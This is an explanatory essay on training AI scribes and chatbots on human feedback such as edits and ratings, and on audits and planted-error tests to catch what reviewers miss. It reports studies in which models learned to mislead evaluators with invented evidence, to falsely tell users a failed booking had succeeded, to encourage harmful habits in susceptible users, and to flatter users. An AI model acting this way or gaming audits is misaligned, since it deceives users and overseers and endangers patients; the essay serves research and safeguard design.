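| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
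| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column gives the false positive rate, which rose by 24.1, 23.5 and 18.3 percentage points. Subtracting it from 100% gives the share of wrong outputs that evaluators didn't accept, which is close to the detection probability d. In the first row, that share fell from 59% to 35%, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. On programming, it fell from 70% to 52%.

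The evaluators were no less careful with the trained model's outputs. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained. On programming, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Here d fell because the drafts' errors had changed, whereas complacency can lower d even when the errors stay the same.

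The increase was also widespread, with error rates rising for 71% and 76% of evaluators in the two reading experiments and for 90% in programming. The programming result comes from only ten people, however, and barely reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.049).

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models directly on correctness. Accuracy rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than with training on approval. On the reading task, this model's explanations were often unconvincing, so evaluators tended to say they were unsure. A company choosing between the two models by approval would therefore have picked the one trained on approval, even though its accuracy had barely improved.

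### How the wrong answers changed

The reading model already made up evidence before training, but that evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. Training made it more persuasive. On a question about moving funds to open-access journals, the model defended the wrong answer with a made-up quotation full of economic statistics. An evaluator agreed and cited the statistics as the reason. The trained model also argued more consistently. The original model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which revealed the mistake.

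In programming, the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. The trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests, although the model had never seen those tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests and the original's passed 58.3%, but the evaluator caught only the original's error.

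The wrong programs had also become harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely more on their tests. They contained fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Similarly, changing the 50,000 mg dose in the knee patient's note to 1000 mg would replace an obvious error with a plausible one.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs from the model's internal activity. This method did little better than guessing, although it had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

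### The failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found two serious problems with the reading task. During training, the reward models weren't given the passage, so they could score how convincing an argument sounded but not check whether it was true. The code also cut the passages given to the model being trained to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of their average length. According to a check with GPT-4o, 86–88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to determine the answer.

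So the model usually had to guess, and its reward depended on how well it defended the guess. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, the model gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of its answers.

They then repaired the setup by giving both models the full passages, switching to a newer language model that could handle the length, and having it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Most of the improvement therefore came from access to the full passages.

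According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that they limited the information intentionally, because real evaluators can't read everything either. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper never mentions this and that a developer would normally treat such cuts as a bug. They have a good case against calling the setup standard practice, but the control experiment complicates their explanation a little. If it used the same shortened passages, the model could still become more accurate when the reward depended on correctness.

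Chandna and colleagues also did not test the main finding about people in their replication. They reran only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the human evaluation, so they don't know whether people found the repaired model's remaining wrong answers more convincing. For the programming experiment, they found that the experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs, but they did not retrain that model.

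Greater accuracy can reduce the number of wrong answers that evaluators accept, even if the remaining errors become harder to detect. In the original experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward, about 48 of 100 answers were wrong before training and 50 afterwards. By a rough calculation from the false positive rates in the table, evaluators would have accepted about 22 wrong answers before training and 35 after. In the repaired experiment, the number of wrong answers fell from 51 to 28. Even if the remaining errors had become as persuasive as those in the original experiment, evaluators would have accepted about 24 before training and 20 after.

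The repaired version of the experiment resembles an AI scribe whose recording contains the facts it needs, so it can earn a better score by getting them right, while the original resembles a scribe that has to write about something the microphone missed. Real visits include both situations. The original experiment is therefore weak evidence about ordinary training, but it may be a fair model of what happens when the scribe lacks the information to write the correct text.

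### Different answers for different users

Wen and colleagues' model knew nothing about the individual evaluators. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when a model can tell users apart. (Carroll also worked on the failed replication, which doesn't dispute that training on feedback creates an incentive to mislead.)

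In these experiments, a language model simulated the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers counted the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on these conversations and then repeated the process with the retrained model.

In one scenario, the user asked the model to book a ticket or a table, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the model mentioned the error. With training, the model began telling users that the booking had succeeded, or raising doubts about whether they should book at all. This resembles the theoretical example of an agent that hides a failed software installation.

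In another scenario, users asked a chatbot therapist about problems such as gambling or smoking. Most rated good advice highly, but some gave high ratings to replies that encouraged the harmful habit. A short profile described these users as gullible or dependent on the therapist. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their habits while giving the other users appropriate advice.

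The model learned to identify susceptible users even when their profiles did not mention gullibility. In a variant where half of the users were susceptible, the profiles differed only in favourite colour, and the model learned to give harmful advice to users who liked red. In another variant, the model could distinguish users only through the conversation itself, and it made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others.

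Filtering the training data helped in some scenarios and backfired in others. When a second model removed conversations it judged harmful, the booking assistant stopped falsely claiming success and began steering users away from booking, which was harder to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with 2% susceptible users.

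All of the users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues concede that parts of the setup were unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always failed. The results show that a model trained this way can learn to identify and exploit a small group of users whose ratings reward harmful replies, but not how often real users give such ratings.

#### Careless reviewers as a target

The experiment raises the possibility that a drafting model trained to be edited less would write differently for careless reviewers. To do this, it would need some clue about who will review the draft, such as the doctor's name, specialty or earlier notes.

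In the knee patient's note, marking a gap led to 5 edited words and an unmarked error led to an average of 12d. That average would be 10.8 words for a careful doctor with a d of 0.9 and 1.2 for a hurried doctor with a d of 0.1. To minimise editing, the model would mark the gap for the careful doctor and write a plausible guess for the hurried one, who is less likely to notice that it is wrong.

A developer's choice of training examples could make this worse. Suppose 2% of doctors never edit drafts and every doctor writes the same number of notes. If the developer treats the least-edited sixteenth of drafts as good examples, up to 32% of those examples could come from the doctors who never edit, whatever errors the drafts contain.

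Neither Williams and colleagues nor Wen and colleagues tested this hypothesis. Researchers could test it by giving a trained model the same recording with different doctors' profiles and comparing the errors in the drafts. A difference in style alone would be harmless and perhaps welcome, since doctors want different things from a note. Physicians in the Davis pilot differed widely in how much they edited, so a model would have plenty to learn from. But a doctor who edits little may like the drafts, and a model trained on edit counts would not learn to treat her differently from a doctor who doesn't read them.

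### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

User feedback also helped make a widely used product noticeably more sycophantic. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update on April 28.

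The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and probably amplified the shift. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

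OpenAI's checks before release also relied partly on what users liked. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new model, and the automated evaluations generally looked good, though none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the model anyway because users had responded well, and later said this was the wrong decision.

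This is a company's early assessment of its own mistake, and the update changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and newer data. The assessment therefore doesn't show how much of the problem came from the ratings. The fault was also easier to see than a missing allergy, because excessive flattery appears in the reply itself. OpenAI recognised the problem within two days of completing the release. A model with an error that users couldn't see might have done just as well in testing without raising concern after release.

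### Approval compared with editing

None of these experiments used edits as feedback. Several differences between approving a text and editing it should make the effect stronger in drafting.

Reviewers have to decide to approve text, but they can leave it unedited by default. In Wen and colleagues' evaluation, an unsure evaluator counted as not approving the output. A reviewer who is unsure about a sentence and leaves it alone adds nothing to the edit count, just like one who has checked it. Suppose that, of 100 people who read a false statement, 40 believe it, 30 are unsure and 30 recognise the error. The approval rate under Wen and colleagues' rule is 40%, but if only those who recognise the error correct it, 70% leave the statement unedited.

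Editing a draft also takes more work than rating it. A doctor may notice that the draft omits part of the patient's history but decide that it isn't worth typing three sentences to add it. This reluctance lowers d just as inattention does, especially for omissions that take long to fill in. But someone who edits anyway probably has a reason, so an edit may be a more considered judgment than a quick thumbs-down.

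The experiment also excluded some of the least careful evaluators. Wen and colleagues hired 45 people for the reading task and kept 35 after a trial, removing those with very low accuracy, particularly those who agreed with whatever the model argued. For the programming task, they kept 10 of 20 after removing people who cheated or were too careless. A scribe company that trains on all signed notes has no such filter, and its data include notes that doctors signed without reading.

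Other differences should weaken the effect. A doctor is responsible for the note she signs, while a wrong verdict on a reading question cost an evaluator $1.50. She was also present at the visit, whereas the evaluators had three minutes with an unfamiliar passage. Both differences should raise d, though not necessarily to a high value.

A clinical note also gives a model less opportunity to persuade, because it mostly reports what happened. The reading model's output included an argument for its answer, so training could make the argument more persuasive without making the answer more accurate. A model writing a note could still make a wrong diagnosis more convincing by inventing an examination finding that fits it, but the doctor would know whether she had done the examination.

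Perhaps the most important difference is that an edit shows where the fault is. If the doctor changes "left knee" to "right knee", the developer learns which word was wrong and what should replace it, whereas a thumbs-down applies to the whole note. Wen and colleagues collected only judgments of whether an output was correct, and leave open whether more detailed feedback would be harder to exploit. It probably would be for errors that reviewers catch, because the model can learn the correction directly instead of searching for text that people accept.

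Whether a drafting model benefits from this depends on how the developer uses the edits. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training use the edited text, so they preserve the correction, along with any facts the doctor added that the model couldn't have known. A reward for fewer edited words reduces the whole edit to a single number, which is no more specific than a rating. Any doubt the reviewer didn't act on also counts in the draft's favour. The effect Wen and colleagues reported is therefore more likely to appear when developers reward low edit counts than when they train on the corrections.

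## Audits, planted errors and other safeguards

An edit log contains only the changes reviewers made. To learn about the errors they missed, a hospital or vendor needs another source, such as an auditor who listens to the recording or a test with errors planted in the drafts. Both cost much more than counting edits. *Beyond Time Saved* (Ekstrom, 2026) examined six peer-reviewed evaluations of AI scribes in everyday use. None of them assessed automation bias or compared AI notes with human ones in a structured way. The sample was small and hand-picked, and some hospitals may have run checks they never published.

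### Edit rates alongside other checks

Kirchhoff and colleagues advise against using the similarity between draft and final note as a standalone target for managing performance or setting payments, because of Goodhart effects. They would pair it with software that tests whether the two texts mean the same thing and looks for changed doses, negations and medical terms. They would also use structured reviewer ratings and clinical audits of a sample of notes.

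The software would help with short but important edits. Slides from an April 2026 workshop at the US National Academies include an example from Jinoos Yazdany, who directs AI monitoring at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). A patient had serious side effects from the drug tacrolimus, and the decision at the visit was to stop it. The scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus." Correcting this means changing one word, which hardly affects the edit rate, but a check for reversed instructions could flag the error.

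However, the software compares the draft with the signed note. If the doctor overlooks the error, both texts contain "continue" and the software finds no change. The check gives a better idea of which edits matter, but it misses errors the doctor leaves in. To find those, it would have to compare the signed note with the transcript.

Checks of this kind can run on every note at little cost. A vendor could score well on them with vague drafts, since a draft that omits the dose can't state it incorrectly. Kirchhoff and colleagues propose the combination but don't test it, and two of the four authors work for a company that develops diagnostic decision-support software.

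Others worry about doctors editing too little. Bala (2026), in *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?*, advises medical practices to track the share of notes that go out unedited and to treat a physician who stops editing as a warning sign. *Integrating AI Scribes into Medical Education* (2026) recommends that training programmes require doctors to edit every draft.

A physician can meet that requirement by changing a comma. She would also have to change drafts that were already correct, which would make the edit data less useful. In the simulation by Biro and colleagues, some physicians edited faulty drafts without removing the error. Bala's suggestion works better if the practice responds by auditing some of the physician's unedited notes, because she may just be getting good drafts.

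### Auditing drafts that nobody edited

An audit compares a random sample of notes with what happened at the visit. Akhlaghi and colleagues had the transcript, the uncorrected draft and the final note for each visit in their Melbourne emergency department study, which shows that a hospital can collect these texts. With all three, an auditor can count the errors in the drafts and see how many remain in the signed notes. If the drafts contain 20 errors and 15 remain in the signed notes, d is 0.25.

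By checking both the drafts and the signed notes, an auditor can tell why the edit rate is falling. If the drafts have improved, the auditor will find fewer errors in them. If reviewers have become less careful, the auditor will find as many errors in the drafts as before, but more in the signed notes.

There is some evidence that drafts that are edited less can contain more errors. *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a test of AI-written summaries of hospital stays on 100 general medicine admissions. Residents, who are doctors in training, edited a smaller share of the AI summaries than of those written by physicians, but the senior physicians reviewing the summaries flagged more inaccuracies in the AI ones. A hospital that looked only at editing would have chosen the less accurate drafts. The study compared AI and physician drafts at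 one point in time and does not show that training a model to reduce edits caused the difference.

#### How many notes to audit

Physicians in the Davis pilot left 14.9% of notes unedited, so a simple random sample of 100 notes at that rate would include only about 15 unedited ones. A hospital can instead sample unedited notes more heavily and give each one less weight when it calculates the overall error rate.

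Measuring rare errors requires large samples. If auditors find no serious error in 100 unedited notes, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. At Davis, 5.3% of drafts had serious errors. To measure a rate near that to within two percentage points, auditors would need about 480 notes. At 20 minutes per note, the review would take 160 hours of skilled work. Lee's slides suggest that even the monitoring hospitals already have may consist of "dashboards no one has staff to act on".

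#### Choosing what to compare the note with

The recording is usually a better reference than the patient's health record. Lee warns that a later AI summary may repeat an error from a note as confirmed history. An auditor checking the record for a false allergy could then find it in several places, all copied from the first note. But a recording doesn't show which arm the patient pointed to or what the doctor felt during the examination, so the auditor would sometimes need to ask the doctor.

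The recording also has to exist when the audit takes place. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells buyers to find out how long a product keeps the audio, transcripts and final texts for audits. One example of good practice in the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI Clinical Use Guide* (2025) is destroying or de-identifying personal information once it is no longer needed. A hospital that deletes recordings quickly for privacy reasons has to choose its audit sample before deleting them.

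Ekstrom would also compare AI notes with notes the same clinician wrote before using the scribe, because clinicians' own notes have omissions too. For patients with different languages or accents, Ekstrom proposes checking first the transcribed words, then who said them, then what the note leaves out. This would help a vendor see whether a missing symptom was lost in transcription or in summarization.

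#### When the auditor misses errors too

Auditors also overlook errors, but a hospital can estimate how many by comparing their findings with the doctors' corrections. Suppose doctors corrected 60 errors in a set of notes. An auditor who has not seen these corrections checks the same drafts against the recordings and finds 90 errors, including 30 that the doctors corrected. The auditor found half of the errors the doctors corrected, so the 90 errors are probably about half of the total, which would be about 180. The doctors corrected 30 of the 90 errors the auditor found, so their d is about 1/3.

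This method uses real errors and creates no new risk for patients. It assumes that an error the doctors miss is no harder than average for the auditor to find. That is doubtful for omissions, which are hard for everyone to find. If the doctors and the auditor tend to find the same obvious errors and miss the same omissions, the estimate of 180 is too low.

A vendor can also game an audit. If it chooses the notes, it can leave out difficult visits, and if it knows the checklist, it can improve only the items on it. This is partly why it matters who runs the audit. NHS England tells hospitals to collect and analyse their monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. Ekstrom gives no credit for a vendor's "note quality score" unless the vendor discloses how it calculates the score.

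### Planting errors to measure detection

A hospital can also estimate d by planting known errors in drafts and measuring the share that reviewers correct. It can then divide the number of real errors they corrected by d to estimate how many the drafts contained.

| | First period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Real errors corrected | 60 | 40 |
| Share of planted errors caught (d) | 1/3 | 1/6 |
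| Estimated errors in the drafts | 180 | 240 |
| Estimated retained errors | 120 | 200 |

In this example, errors in the drafts rose by a third and errors left after review rose by two thirds, yet the drafts seem to have improved because corrections fell by a third.

The precision of the estimate depends on how precisely the hospital measures d, the share of errors that doctors catch. If the hospital plants 30 errors and doctors catch 10, the 95% confidence interval for d runs from about 0.19 to 0.51, so 60 corrections could correspond to between about 120 and 310 errors. With 300 planted errors and the same catch rate, the range narrows to between about 155 and 210. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in d from 1/3 to 1/6, the hospital would need about 105 planted errors in each period.

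The hospital must also separate corrections of real errors from other edits. Guo and colleagues found in interviews that clinicians also edit notes for billing and legal reasons. If 20 of the 60 corrections in the first period were changes made for an insurer, the estimate would drop from 180 errors to 120.

#### Are planted errors as visible as real ones?

The calculation assumes that reviewers notice planted errors as often as real ones. If doctors catch 1/3 of the planted errors but only 1/6 of the real ones, 60 corrections mean there were 360 real errors, twice the estimate of 180.

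Combining different kinds of error can also distort the estimate. Suppose doctors correct 45 obvious errors, for which d is 0.9, and 15 omissions, for which d is 0.2. The drafts contained 50 obvious errors and 75 omissions, so 65 errors remain. If the hospital plants equal numbers of each kind and uses the average d of 0.55, it will estimate that only 49 remain. It should therefore estimate d separately for each kind. But omissions are difficult to plant because the same fact often appears elsewhere in the note, as Fox and colleagues found.

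A vendor could exploit the assumption that doctors catch planted and real errors at the same rate by planting errors that are easy to spot. If doctors caught 2/3 of the planted errors instead of 1/3, 60 corrections would imply 90 real errors instead of 180. Doctors could also learn what planted errors look like and search only for those.

#### Planting errors in live records

A planted error that a doctor misses could harm a patient. If someone changes a dose in a real draft, software could restore the original text and tell the doctor about the test as soon as she signs, but she may already have ordered the wrong amount. A fault in the software could also leave the error in the record.

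Biro and colleagues' simulation and DeepScribe's tests of its auditors avoid this danger, but people may read differently when nothing depends on the result. A compromise would be to plant only harmless errors in live notes, such as changing the number of children a patient has. But doctors may read family details less carefully than the medication list, so harmless errors could give a poor estimate of d for dangerous ones.

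Telling doctors about the programme might make them more careful. This would be good for patients, but the measured d would then apply only while the programme was running.

### Monitoring after release

Users can report errors without any audit. In a large US hospital system, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied safety problems that healthcare providers described in feedback about their AI scribe. The reports pointed to risks from transcription errors, most significantly in medication and treatment. According to Yazdany's slides, UCSF is building language models to tag critical safety events in such feedback. Reports are easy to collect and, unlike edits, can explain why an error was dangerous. But doctors can report only the errors they notice, so a drop in reports is as hard to interpret as a drop in edits.

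Some errors come to light only after the doctor signs the note. Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, propose following errors from the visit through the signed note to later notes, referrals, orders and AI summaries. For example, if the scribe leaves out a patient's breathlessness, researchers would check whether the next clinician learned of it and whether the omission affected care. Such studies would provide useful evidence about errors the first reviewer missed. But they would be slow and would still miss errors that nobody discovers, and someone would have to trace each later problem back to the original draft.

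UCSF's monitoring platform for clinical AI covers automation bias, among other things. It tracks whether doctors' editing changes over time, separately for the patient's history and for the assessment and plan. Yazdany's slides credit this work to Garcia-Agundez and colleagues, who presented it at a 2026 conference.

The timing of a trend in editing can help show whether the drafts or the reviewers changed, though the trend alone is not enough. A sudden drop after a model update suggests that the drafts changed, for better or worse, while a slow decline under the same model suggests that reviewers are reading less closely. There are other possible explanations, such as doctors learning to speak more clearly for the microphone. To make this comparison, the hospital has to know when the model changed. The Australian Commission warns that updates may not be obvious, and Kirchhoff and colleagues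 include a version identifier among the data every hospital should record.

#### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance recommends monitoring AI scribes but gives little detail on how to use edits. The second version of NHS England's guidance calls for ongoing audits of clinical documentation and suggests that hospitals monitor error reports and usage, and compare the performance figures they receive with their own observations. NHS England published a third version in July 2026 and plans further guidance on evaluation and monitoring during 2026 and 2027.

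The Australian Commission requires clinicians to review every draft and wants them to watch for automation bias. In its *AI Safety Scenario* (2025), it asks them to note good and bad summaries, discuss these with colleagues and tell the developer if quality deteriorates. Neither of its two documents recommends tracking edit rates or auditing notes against recordings. Monitoring therefore depends on what clinicians notice, and if they become less vigilant, they may think the scribe is improving.

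In their editorial, Coiera and Fraile-Navarro suggest that regulators could require companies to monitor products after release, report incidents involving generative medical AI and re-evaluate a scribe when its underlying model changes. Re-evaluation would be useful if a company retrains on edits, because each new model may make different errors. It would also be expensive for a company that releases new versions often.

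### Treating unedited text as unlabelled

The safeguards described so far help people detect a problem. A developer can also make the problem less likely by changing how the model learns from edits, most directly by no longer treating unedited text as approved.

How much an unedited statement reveals depends on d. Suppose drafts contain 1,000 statements, of which 50 are wrong, and reviewers change only wrong ones. If d is 1/3, they correct about 17, leaving 33 wrong among 983 unedited statements, or 3.4%. If d is 0.9, only 0.5% of the unedited statements are wrong. If nobody reads the drafts, the figure stays at 5%. In general, if a share e of statements is wrong at first, the share of wrong statements among those left unedited is:

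e(1 − d) / (1 − ed)

A developer who doesn't know d should therefore treat unedited text as unlabelled, neither right nor wrong. The training method by Yao and colleagues raised the probability of words that users kept as well as words they added. A more cautious version would learn only from the corrections, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model to stop the rest of the text from changing unpredictably. The developer would still need to filter the corrections for facts that weren't available to the model.

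In reinforcement learning, removing unedited drafts from the data may not help. If each edited word subtracts one point, an unedited draft scores zero. In the simplest form of this training, a draft that scores zero doesn't change the model, so removing it has no effect. Training still makes heavily edited drafts less likely, so other drafts become more likely, including those with errors that nobody notices. Cursor may have had a similar problem when it discarded broken tool calls and its model began to produce more of them.

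A better approach is to audit a random sample of drafts, including unedited ones, and penalise every confirmed error equally, whether or not the reviewer noticed it. In the five-draft example, leaving out the allergy and the dose would then draw the same penalty as getting them obviously wrong. The control experiment by Wen and colleagues, which rewarded correctness, somewhat supports this. But they had answer keys, while a scribe company has to pay someone to establish the right answer.

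#### Setting a price for uncertainty

The developer should also stop counting the words a doctor types into a marked gap as ordinary edits, because counting them rewards the model for guessing. But if marking a gap carries no penalty, the model can avoid every penalty by marking everything as a gap, much as Composer avoided penalties by asking questions.

A small penalty for marked gaps can keep the model from leaving a gap whenever it is less than certain. Suppose the model loses 12 points for a wrong fact, whether or not anyone notices it, and m points for a marked gap. If its guess has a probability p of being right, it loses 12(1 − p) points on average by guessing, so it does better by marking the gap when p is below 1 − m/12. It should guess only when it is at least 58% sure if m = 5, or at least 80% sure if m = 2.4. The developer could make the penalty for an error much larger for a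 drug allergy, where a wrong guess could be fatal.

Another option is to have a fixed rule, rather than the trained model, decide when to mark missing information. Training the model to reduce edits then can't remove the marks. *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026) describes a system that drafts reports about patients with chronic diseases from their medications, device readings and conversations. It uses a fixed template, explicitly marks missing data and shows clinicians each section of text next to charts of the supporting data. This approach is easiest with structured data, since a rule can detect a missing blood pressure reading more easily than a mumbled drug name.

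### What it would cost to discard edits

Edits are probably the cheapest expert feedback a company can get, which is a reason to train on them despite these problems. Suppose 1,000 notes contain 200 errors and doctors correct a third of them (d = 1/3) as part of their normal work. That yields about 67 corrections. An auditor who finds 90% of errors would have to check about 370 notes to collect as many, which would take more than 120 hours at 20 minutes per note.

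Refusing to use the edits would also hurt patients if the next model repeated errors that doctors had already corrected many times. But the 67 corrections are mostly of errors that doctors find easily, whereas the auditor's 67 would include more that they miss. A sensible company could use edits to fix common, visible errors and spend its audit budget on drafts with few edits.

Training on clinicians' edits also raises the issue of patient consent. The Australian Commission's guide requires explicit consent for secondary uses of patient data and asks clinicians to confirm how their organisation obtains it when an AI tool trains on such data. A signed note contains health information even if the developer wants only the corrected words.

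### Keeping some audits out of training

A developer who rewards a model for doing well in audits needs separate audits to judge the result, because the model can learn to satisfy the ones used in training. For example, if auditors check medications carefully but skip family history, training on their findings will remove errors from the medication list but do little about errors elsewhere. A second team using the same checklist would miss the same errors, so the separate audit should use different people and, ideally, a different method.

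Similarly, when Williams and colleagues filtered their training data, the booking assistant replaced one harmful behaviour with another that was harder to detect.

Another reason to keep the results of planted-error tests out of the reward is that a model rewarded when reviewers detect a high share of its errors could score well by making its mistakes ridiculous. In the five-draft example, draft A, with its allergy to pencils, had the highest d of the drafts with errors. Similarly, if hospitals pay doctors according to how many planted errors they catch, a doctor could benefit from hunting for planted errors and neglecting the real ones.

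Separation also weakens if a company uses the same held-out notes to choose among many versions, because part of the winner's lead will be luck. The company can keep the final check independent by choosing a version on one set of notes and auditing it on new ones. This is practical for a scribe that changes a few times a year. Cursor can release a new model every five hours, so careful human audits of every version would be almost impossible, and the company would have to decide which versions to audit before seeing their scores.
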